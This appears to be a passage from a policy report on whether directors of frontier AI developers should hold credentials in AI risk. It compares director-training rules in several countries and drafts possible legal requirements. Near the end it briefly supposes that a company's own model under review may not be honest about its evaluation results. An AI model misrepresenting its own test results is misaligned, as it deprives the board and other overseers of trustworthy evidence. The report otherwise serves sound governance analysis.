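There is better evidence that fear of liability makes independent directors leave. Naaraayanan's *Does personal liability deter individuals from serving as independent directors* studies an earlier Indian reform that exposed them to more personal liability. Their annual turnover rose from 10.2% to 13.9% around the reform, mostly through resignations. Turnover did not rise significantly among inside directors, whom the reform did not affect, so a bad year for Indian business is a less likely explanation. No similar comparison exists for the test, and its effect would be hard to separate from that of liability because the same directors faced both.

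The number of people in the databank rose from 42,979 on 16 May 2026, according to Business Standard, to 44,681 on 17 July, according to Independent Director's Databank. Anyone who hopes to become an independent director can register, so the total is weak evidence of whether the industry experts Khosla had in mind are still willing to serve.

By the July date, 30,001 people had passed, or 67% of those registered. This isn't a pass rate, because many of the others are exempt or still have time to pass, exempt people are allowed to take the test, and the figure doesn't include how many attempts each person needed.

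None of this shows whether the test improved boards. Vig (2024), in *Proficiency of independent directors*, interviewed Indian board members, who saw advantages and disadvantages in the test and stressed training and mentoring. Interviews can't measure whether companies with tested directors had fewer frauds. Comparing tested directors with exempt ones wouldn't isolate the test's effect either, because exempt directors have more experience. A researcher could get closer by comparing people who registered just before and just after reaching three years' experience, since they should be alike in most other ways. Even that comparison could be biased, because the people least confident of passing may have delayed registering until they were exempt.

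The securities regulator, SEBI, is now consulting on a network in which independent directors would learn from case studies and from each other, with AI among the subjects. IANS's *SEBI mulls capacity building network for independent directors* (2026) reports that SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said in November that one-time induction and occasional training were no longer enough.

### A named course or a number of hours

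In Malaysia, first-time directors of listed companies and all directors of newly listed companies must complete a course called the Mandatory Accreditation Programme, according to Bernama, the national news agency. The stock exchange, Bursa Malaysia, sets this requirement in its listing rules. The Star reported in *ICDM to conduct Bursa's PLC director accreditation programme* (2021) that the exchange had appointed the Institute of Corporate Directors Malaysia to run the programme.

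"Accreditation" here refers to a course for directors, not to the outside check on certifiers that UKAS and ANAB carry out. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2025* (2025) describes the duty as one to "attend". A director who attends has satisfied the rule, whether or not they learned the material.

The programme is still a useful precedent because the exchange has already added a subject to it. In 2023, the exchange and the securities regulator added a Part II on sustainability to the original course, which covers governance and directors' duties and liabilities and is now Part I (Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC, Bursa Roll Out Mandatory Sustainability Onboarding Programme for Directors of PLCs* (2023)). New directors have 18 months to complete Part II. An exchange could add an AI module in the same way, without waiting for legislation.

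Singapore's exchange prescribes training but lets several organisations provide it. First-time directors of companies listed there must train in a director's roles and responsibilities within a year of appointment, under a practice note from SGX (2018). One recognised provider is a partnership between the accountants' institute ISCA and the advisory firm SAC Capital. The exchange tightened the requirements in February 2024, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *SGX RegCo enhances mandatory training requirements for directors with no prior experience* (2024). A company's nominating committee can waive the training if it judges that a new director has enough other experience, but the announcement of the appointment must then give the committee's reasons. Poor reasons could therefore cause some embarrassment, whereas India's exemptions apply automatically to anyone with the required years of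 experience.

Singapore also required every director of its listed companies to attend one of several approved courses on sustainability, and each company had to confirm in its sustainability report that its directors had done so, according to Mondo Visione's *SGX RegCo announces start of sustainability training for company directors*. Competition between providers helps keep prices down and prevents one institute from controlling the subject. It may also reward the provider with the easiest course, particularly if directors only need to show that they attended.

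Under Hong Kong listing rules in force since July 2025, a first-time director must complete at least 24 hours of training within 18 months of appointment. The minimum is 12 hours for someone who has recently been a director of a company listed elsewhere. All directors must also train every year, with no minimum number of hours. The exchange lists the topics, which include directors' duties, risk management and developments in the company's industry, and lets companies choose the provider.

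The last of these topics has no equivalent in India's test. For a frontier developer, "developments in the industry" would include dangerous-capability evaluations and security incidents. A serious board could satisfy much of the rule by studying these, but a less serious one could hold a seminar on market trends instead. The rule requires a minimum number of hours but no test, so it guarantees little beyond the time directors spend.

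### Describing the expertise instead

The United States took another approach after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make listed companies disclose whether their audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, includes at least one "financial expert". A company that has none must explain why.

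The SEC's rule of 2003 names no degree, licence or exam. An expert must have five attributes:

- an understanding of accounting principles and financial statements;
- the ability to assess how those principles apply to estimates, accruals and reserves;
- experience of preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating accounts about as complex as the company's own, or of actively supervising people who do so;
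- an understanding of internal controls over financial reporting;
- an understanding of what an audit committee does.

The rule then lists how a person can have acquired these attributes. The list includes working as a finance chief or auditor, supervising someone in such a job, and assessing companies or auditors from outside, and it ends with "other relevant experience".

The third attribute adjusts to the company, which no general exam can do. Someone who had done a small shop's accounts for years would not qualify as an expert for a global bank. The definition also goes out of date more slowly than a list of questions.

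The weakness of the SEC's financial expert rule is that the company's own board decides who qualifies. The SEC first proposed a narrower definition and widened it after companies complained that too few people would meet it. Under the wider definition, a former chief executive can qualify by having supervised a finance chief, though that supervision may not have involved reading the accounts closely. The SEC also said that naming someone as the expert does not increase that person's duties or liability. This probably made directors more willing to accept the label, and India's experience with liability suggests the precaution was sensible.

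The European Central Bank (ECB) itself assesses every director whom the euro area's largest banks appoint, and it does not require directors to hold a certificate. Its 2021 guide lists five criteria: experience; reputation; conflicts of interest and independence of mind; time for the job; and whether the board as a whole has the knowledge it needs.

The ECB normally presumes that a non-executive director knows enough after three years of recent, relevant, high-level management experience, and a chair after ten. Candidates below the threshold get a closer assessment and may still be suitable if, for instance, the rest of the board makes up for what they lack. The ECB can interview candidates and can approve one on condition that they take specific training. That training addresses a gap found in the particular candidate, whereas India and Malaysia require everyone to cover the same material.

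Under the fifth criterion, the supervisor can object if a bank's board has no expert on derivatives, though the board doesn't need many. Because the ECB can reject a candidate, its assessment is by far the most demanding of the requirements for directors described here. It is also the most expensive, because the supervisor's own staff must know enough to judge the answers. No regulator of frontier AI developers has comparable power over who joins their boards.

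### A certificate that a regulator designs

France's certification for data protection officers falls between a private certificate and a government exam. European privacy law requires many organisations to appoint such an officer, who advises on the law and checks that the organisation follows it. In 2018 the French data protection authority, CNIL, published a list of 17 skills that an officer should have and minimum requirements for an exam. Private certifiers approved by CNIL write the questions, run the exam and issue the certificates.

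The certificate is voluntary and gives its holder no extra legal powers. Because organisations can appoint officers who don't have it, CNIL could set a fairly high standard without causing a shortage of officers.

Candidates need two years' relevant experience, or two years in any field plus at least 35 hours of training in data protection. The exam has at least 100 multiple-choice questions, of which 30% must be practical cases. Candidates have to get 75% right overall and at least 50% in each of three areas: the law, how an organisation shows that it complies, and security. The certificate lasts three years.

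The minimum score in each area prevents a problem with PECB's auditor exam, which a candidate could pass despite getting every AI question wrong. It costs the certifier almost nothing. If a regulator created a similar scheme for frontier developers and included loss of control as an area, a candidate who skipped that subject would probably fail, however well they knew the law.

CNIL, the authority that enforces the law, also decides what job the exam is for and what that job requires, and competing certifiers have to test for those requirements. Accreditation leaves the choice of job to the certifier.

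### Whether expert directors make companies safer

Research on financial expertise gives the best available hint of what a rule about AI expertise might achieve, because it is older and its outcomes are easier to measure. *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2005) compared 159 American companies that had to correct their published earnings with companies of similar size in the same industries that did not. Corrections were less likely at companies with a financially expert independent director on the board or audit committee. Board or audit committee independence alone made no difference.

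This does not prove that the experts prevented the errors. Careful companies may be more likely to appoint experts, and experts who look at the books before joining can turn down companies that seem likely to have a scandal. Either would produce the same pattern even if the experts did nothing after joining. Matching companies by size and industry does not rule this out, because companies that match on both can still differ in how careful their managers are.

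DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005) avoided part of this problem by looking at share prices. In *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?* they studied 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees before the Sarbanes-Oxley rules applied. Over the three days around the announcement, prices tended to rise if the new member was an accounting expert, but not if the member was another kind of financial expert, such as the former chief executives who qualify under the SEC's final definition. The accounting effect appeared only at companies whose governance was already fairly strong. Investors can be wrong, and an appointment may also signal other good news about a company, but the result supports the critics who thought the SEC's definition too broad.

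Knowing more does not always make directors more cautious. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 financial crisis and did worse during it. Self-selection could again partly explain this, because a bank that plans to take complicated risks has good reason to recruit people who understand them.

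The experts may also have understood the risks and judged them worth taking for shareholders, who would keep the profits in good years and could lose only their investment in a bad one. The board of a frontier developer could face similar incentives. A director who understood evaluations well could notice that a biology score was misleadingly low and still vote to release the model. An exam can test whether a director would notice the problem, but how the director votes depends on whom they answer to. The ECB assesses conflicts of interest and independence of mind as well as experience, while India's test measures only knowledge.

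## Writing a credential requirement for directors of frontier developers

Lawmakers who want a frontier developer's directors to understand catastrophic risk have little law to build on. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice contain rules on how a developer organises its safety work, but none requires any director to be competent in AI risk.

### What laws and proposals ask of boards

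*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a large frontier developer's safety framework to describe its "internal governance practices". The developer chooses those practices and could leave the board out of them. The act's whistleblower rules do involve directors. The company must give safety staff a way to report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. A director could therefore receive a warning that a biology evaluation was badly run without having learned what such an evaluation is.

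SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer promised in its framework that two directors would pass a test on evaluations, the state could enforce that promise without a new law. The developer could later drop the promise, but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

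New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same rule on internal governance as California's law. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew it at least every two years. The statement must identify the company's main owners and three contacts, but not its directors. The act lacks whistleblower protections, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out, so it has no equivalent of California's quarterly reports to directors. The new office can add reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. It could probably use that power to ask what each director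 knows about AI risk, but not to require a minimum level of knowledge.

The EU's Code goes furthest on boards. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company can partly meet its duty to define responsibilities by assigning oversight of systemic risk to a board committee or another suitable independent body. Someone must also give that body assurance that the company's risk processes are adequate. The Code lists qualifications for model evaluators, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in a directly relevant field, but none for the directors who decide what to do about the results.

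Recent American proposals concentrate on companies and regulators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of the whole industry. As summarized in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), none of the five concerns boards. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the US House introduced in July, would require independent audits of larger developers and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model. The Canary Institute's analysis of the bill, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, mentions no rule for directors.

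A director requirement could still fit into some of these proposals. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wants the federal government to hold developers' safety frameworks to minimum standards, one of which could cover board competence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating large developers as companies instead of individual models, and a rule about directors would suit that approach.

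The closest published proposal appears to be in Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, an article in a Harvard law journal. They studied the unusual corporate structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and concluded that these have many shortcomings. They propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. A committee makes particular directors responsible for safety, but it doesn't by itself ensure that they can interpret an evaluation.

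### Which companies, and which law

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a large frontier developer partly by revenue, with a threshold of $500 million a year. A director requirement that used this definition would not cover a developer with billions in funding but no revenue. The FRONTIER Act also counts spending on AI development, which is a better test because a model can be dangerous before its developer earns anything from it.

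Either way, the rule would apply to few people. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter said in a statement published alongside the European Commission's text that they had assumed the chapter would cover 5–15 companies. If each has nine directors, the rule would apply to 45–135 people, too few to attract a company that sells exams for profit.

The law of the state where a company is incorporated, often Delaware, usually governs who can be a director, so a California or New York rule on directors' qualifications would invite a legal challenge from companies incorporated elsewhere. California cities are even more constrained, because the state's SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

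The federal FRONTIER Act would restrict the states further by displacing their rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. A state requirement that directors be competent might survive, but a milder requirement that companies disclose their directors' expertise could be displaced, because disclosure is a form of transparency.

An investor can avoid these problems by writing the requirement into a funding agreement. The contract could make competence a condition for one or two board seats and let the investor withhold later payments if the seats stay empty. But it would bind only that company, and a developer with many eager investors could refuse it. Promises in a company's own framework also bind only that company. Amodei says of self-regulation in general that the public is at risk if even one company defects.

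### Six ways to write the rule

The table gives workable terms for each approach. The periods are illustrative, but any real rule would need to settle all four points.

| Approach | Who must meet it | By when | Renewal | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an existing credential | every director | 12 months after appointment | on the credential's own cycle | the director leaves at the next annual meeting |
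| Accept credentials as partial evidence | two directors on the safety committee | before joining the committee | fresh evidence every two years | the committee seat passes to someone else |
| Add a frontier-risk module to an existing exam | every member of the safety committee | six months after joining | a new module each year | no vote on releases until the director passes |
| Have a regulator approve a new syllabus | two directors on the safety committee | before joining, or within a year for sitting directors | a yearly update and a full exam every three years | the director leaves the committee but can stay on the board |
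| Require competence of the whole board | the board together | at all times, with six months to fill a gap | a yearly review | an independent adviser fills the gap |
| Require only disclosure | nobody; the company reports | the next annual filing | yearly | a penalty for missing or misleading statements |

Naming an existing credential is the simplest approach. Anyone can check whether a director holds it, and the rule could take effect almost immediately. But the AIGP probably has only two or three questions that plausibly concern catastrophic risk, and the PECB and ISACA exams have none. Naming a credential would also let a private body decide part of what the law requires. If a legislature had named the AIGP in 2024 because its syllabus covered "ongoing issues and concerns", the law would still have required the AIGP after IAPP removed that domain a year later.

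Treating credentials as partial evidence is fairer to people who learned about AI risk at work. A former evaluator could qualify through experience, while an AIGP holder would get credit for knowing the law. The danger is that a company's nominating committee would decide how much each credential or job counts, much as American boards decide who is a "financial expert". A good rule would make the committee record which subjects each one shows knowledge of. A certificate whose exam doesn't cover evaluations could then count only toward other subjects.

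An added module could use a certifier's existing test centres, identity checks and experience in writing exams. It would need its own pass mark, since otherwise a candidate could fail it and still pass overall by doing well on privacy law. It would also have to be optional for everyone else, because a hospital's compliance officer, for example, has no use for it. If each of the 5–15 companies had three directors on its safety committee, 15–45 people would need the module. Splitting a maintenance cost of $500,000 a year among them would come to about $11,000–$33,000 each, a small expense for a frontier developer. Keeping the exam questions good would be harder with so few candidates. Certifiers find bad questions partly by checking whether strong candidates get them right, and that takes many candidates. Questions would also leak quickly among directors who know each other.

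A regulator that approves its own syllabus, as CNIL does for French data protection officers, could design the exam around a director's job. It could also use better material than a private certifier could. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, and from January 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary each year. Examiners could turn those incidents into mock board papers, leaving the flaws in for candidates to find. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, New York will charge large developers for the cost of administering it, and a similar levy could pay for the exam.

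It would be hard to find people to write and mark the exam. The chairs of the EU's drafting group warned that the EU's AI Office would lose much of the available talent to bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute unless it hired faster and improved its recruitment methods. A regulator that struggles to hire evaluators for its main work would have difficulty sparing any for exams.

Requiring competence of the board as a whole fits how boards work, since members rely on each other's knowledge. A company could combine an evaluator, a security specialist and an experienced finance chief without expecting any of them to know everything. But each director could assume that someone else understood the biology results, so the rule should make the board name the director it relies on for each subject. The rule also needs an outside judge with some power over companies, as the European Central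 Bank has over banks, because companies that assess themselves will tend to find themselves competent.

Disclosure is the cheapest approach and leaves shareholders free to elect whomever they like. Its value depends on what companies must disclose. A company could truthfully say that its board includes a certified AI governance professional and reveal nothing about catastrophic risk. If it had to name a director who understands each of the ten checklist subjects and explain how it knows, a certificate would be much less likely to suffice. SB 53 already bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, which would probably protect a company that is optimistic about its directors' knowledge.

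A combination would probably work best: a duty on the whole board, at least two named directors, and public evidence for each subject. It might read like this:

> The board of a large frontier developer must include at least two non-executive directors who can judge whether the evidence about catastrophic risk supports a decision to train, use or release a model. Each year the company must publish these directors' names and evidence that they are competent in each subject on the regulator's list. A certificate counts as evidence only for the subjects its exam covers. If the board has fewer than two such directors, it must appoint an independent adviser within 30 days and fill the vacancy within six months. Until it fills the vacancy, the board may approve a release only after receiving the adviser's written opinion. A breach of this section does not invalidate a decision to delay, restrict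 or stop a model.

Suppose a board votes five to four to stop a training run, and one of the five has let a certificate lapse. Without the requirement's last sentence, an executive or shareholder who wanted the run to continue could ask a court to throw out the vote. India's rule, by contrast, doesn't make clear what happens when a sitting director fails.

### How a requirement could fail

Syllabuses lag behind the models. An exam updated on IAPP's yearly cycle could not have covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face before February 2027, and a director who passed in January 2027 would not need to renew until 2029. A regulator could measure the lag by listing the previous year's serious incidents and changes to safety frameworks, then counting how many the exam could ask about. One remedy is to update the scenarios often but keep the syllabus to general skills that stay useful as models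 change, such as telling whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test.

If candidates or their employers choose and pay the exam provider, an easy exam attracts more customers. An unusually high pass rate would be a warning sign if the provider's successful candidates also did worse than others on a common test. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report each year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. The office could review exam providers in the same way. Paying the provider from a levy on all developers would also help, because no single developer could take its business elsewhere.

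Directors could also meet the requirement without learning much, by memorising definitions on a two-day revision course and forgetting them within months. A regulator could check for this by giving an unfamiliar, flawed board paper to directors who had passed and to similar people who hadn't taken the exam. With 30 people in each group, the share who found the flaw would have to differ by about 25 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so a small benefit would be hard to prove. The regulator could also read board minutes. The certificates have probably changed nothing if a board has had certified directors for two years and its minutes don't include a single question about how the company tested a model.

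A strict rule might shrink the pool of independent directors. Many people who understand dangerous-capability evaluations have worked for a frontier developer, own shares in one, or run an organisation that depends on access to its models. If every director had to be an expert, boards could become more knowledgeable but less independent. Requiring two experts instead of nine avoids most of this problem. Signs of a shrinking pool would be long vacancies, the same few names on several boards, and a rising share of directors with financial ties to the industry. Resignations alone would be poor evidence, as India's experience shows, so a regulator should compare them with resignations at AI companies just below the rule's threshold.

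The last weakness is that AI models can pass professional exams. GPT-4 passed a simulated American bar exam in 2023, and by the end of 2025 several models could pass mock versions of all three levels of the CFA exams for investment professionals, which people usually need years to complete. AI governance exams are probably easier for a model, since most of their questions are multiple choice and concern published laws and standards.

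The immediate problem is cheating, especially in exams that candidates take at home. A certifier could compare pass rates at home and in test centres, and retest a random sample of candidates in person. A deeper problem is that any director with a laptop can now get much of what these exams measure from an AI model. A certifier can find out how much by running current models on its own exam each year.

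Directors' knowledge is still useful. A model might well spot that a biology score was too low because the testers had marked refusals as wrong answers, and a board could sensibly use a model as an extra check. But the company's own model may be the one under review, with its honesty in doubt, and the company is unlikely to want a competitor's model to see its test results. Directors of a frontier developer therefore have more reason than most to learn to judge such a paper unaided. An oral exam would test that ability better than multiple choice. The examiner could hand over a board paper, listen to the candidate's questions, and then change a fact to see whether the candidate's view changes.

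### Independence and access to experts

Some people would say that a credential requirement is misplaced, because directors fail through weakness or self-interest more often than through ignorance. A director who owes their seat to the chief executive may understand a worrying evaluation and still approve the release. The record of bank boards with financial experts before the 2007–2008 crisis gives this objection some support. On this view, the law should instead give directors secure terms, remove their financial stake in a quick release, and let them hire experts of their choice at the company's expense.

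Other critics doubt that changes to boards can do much. In its analysis of SB 1047, an earlier bill, the California Assembly quoted a June 2024 open letter by current and former OpenAI employees. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and added, "we do not believe bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient to change this."

It is also becoming easier for directors to consult experts. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. A board could ask to meet them without executives present. A director who knew nothing about biology evaluations could ask the evaluators whether they would release the model, and why.

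The main reply is that somebody still has to use the experts well and decide what to do when they disagree. Agreement between experts can also be misleading. METR agreed with Anthropic's estimate of misalignment risk, but mainly because the models were still too weak to do great harm.

This reply supports having a few directors who understand the evidence, but not requiring every director to hold a certificate. If a legislature could pass only one rule, giving independent directors the right to commission their own evaluation would probably do more good than requiring any credential now on sale. The two rules also complement each other, because the right is most useful to a director who can tell when the existing evaluation is poor.

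### Three candidates for one seat

Suppose a frontier developer has a vacancy on its safety committee and three fictional candidates apply. Joan Brandt is a privacy lawyer who passed the AIGP in March 2026. Peter Whitlock is the retired finance chief of a hospital group, sits on two other boards, and holds the NACD and Carnegie Mellon certificate. Leila Sadeghi ran biology evaluations at another frontier developer for three years and left in 2025. She has no credential and has never been a director.

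The table shows what each CV establishes on the ten-subject checklist.

| Subject | Brandt | Whitlock | Sadeghi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat models | general types of AI harm | nothing specific | biological misuse |
| 2. Capability thresholds | nothing | nothing | probably her former employer's |
| 3. Dangerous-capability evaluations | what red teaming is | nothing | strong in biology, unknown elsewhere |
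| 4. Loss of control | perhaps what misalignment is | nothing specific | unknown |
| 5. Safeguards against misuse | reducing unintended uses | perhaps the basics of AI security | probably some |
| 6. Security of model weights | nothing | perhaps the basics of AI security | unknown |
| 7. Internal use | nothing | nothing | unknown |
| 8. Incident reporting | handling incidents in general | little | unknown |
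| 9. Outside review | little | little | unknown |
| 10. The decision to stop | that a system may need deactivating | nothing specific | unknown |

Sadeghi has the strongest entries. She has three years in a directly relevant field, which is one of the qualifications the Code lists for model evaluators, and neither Brandt nor Whitlock has anything similar. She also has the most unknowns, because her job title doesn't show whether she designed the tests or ran tests designed by others. The committee could ask her former colleagues and read anything she has published. Brandt's and Whitlock's credentials have public descriptions, so the committee can tell roughly what they covered.

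The checklist leaves out much of what makes a good director. Whitlock has probably dealt with executives who wanted a quick answer, but his CV doesn't show whether he ever voted against one. Brandt may be used to telling clients what they don't want to hear. Sadeghi may still own shares in her former employer, which would gain if this company delayed a release. She may also have signed a confidentiality agreement that limits what she can discuss.

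The committee could learn more by giving all three the board paper in which refusals lowered a model's biology score. Brandt might ask whether the company had documented the test and met its legal duties. Whitlock might ask who ran it and whether they report to the executive who wants the release. Sadeghi would probably ask to see results from a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The Code also calls for evaluators to have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough support to find refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

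These are guesses, and the exercise is useful because it could prove them wrong. Whitlock might ask what could make the score too low and keep asking until he got a proper answer, which would count for more than his certificate. The interviewer could then play a chief executive who says that a competitor launched last week and the board must vote today. If Sadeghi found the flaw but agreed to vote anyway, the committee would learn that she can spot a problem and still give in to pressure, which her CV would not show.

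The choice of rule would largely decide who got the seat. A law requiring the AIGP would admit Brandt and exclude Sadeghi, the only candidate who has tested models for dangerous capabilities. A law requiring the NACD certificate would admit only Whitlock. If credentials were partial evidence, all three could apply, and Sadeghi would have the best case on evaluations. She would also be better prepared for a regulator's exam, though she might have to study loss of control and the security of model weights. A rule about the whole board would let the company appoint Sadeghi and rely on an existing director with experience like Whitlock's to manage the argument with the chief executive.

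Under a simple disclosure rule, the company could appoint Brandt and truthfully announce that its safety committee now had a certified AI governance professional. If it had to report subject by subject, it would have nothing to enter for her under capability thresholds, the security of model weights or the use of unreleased models.
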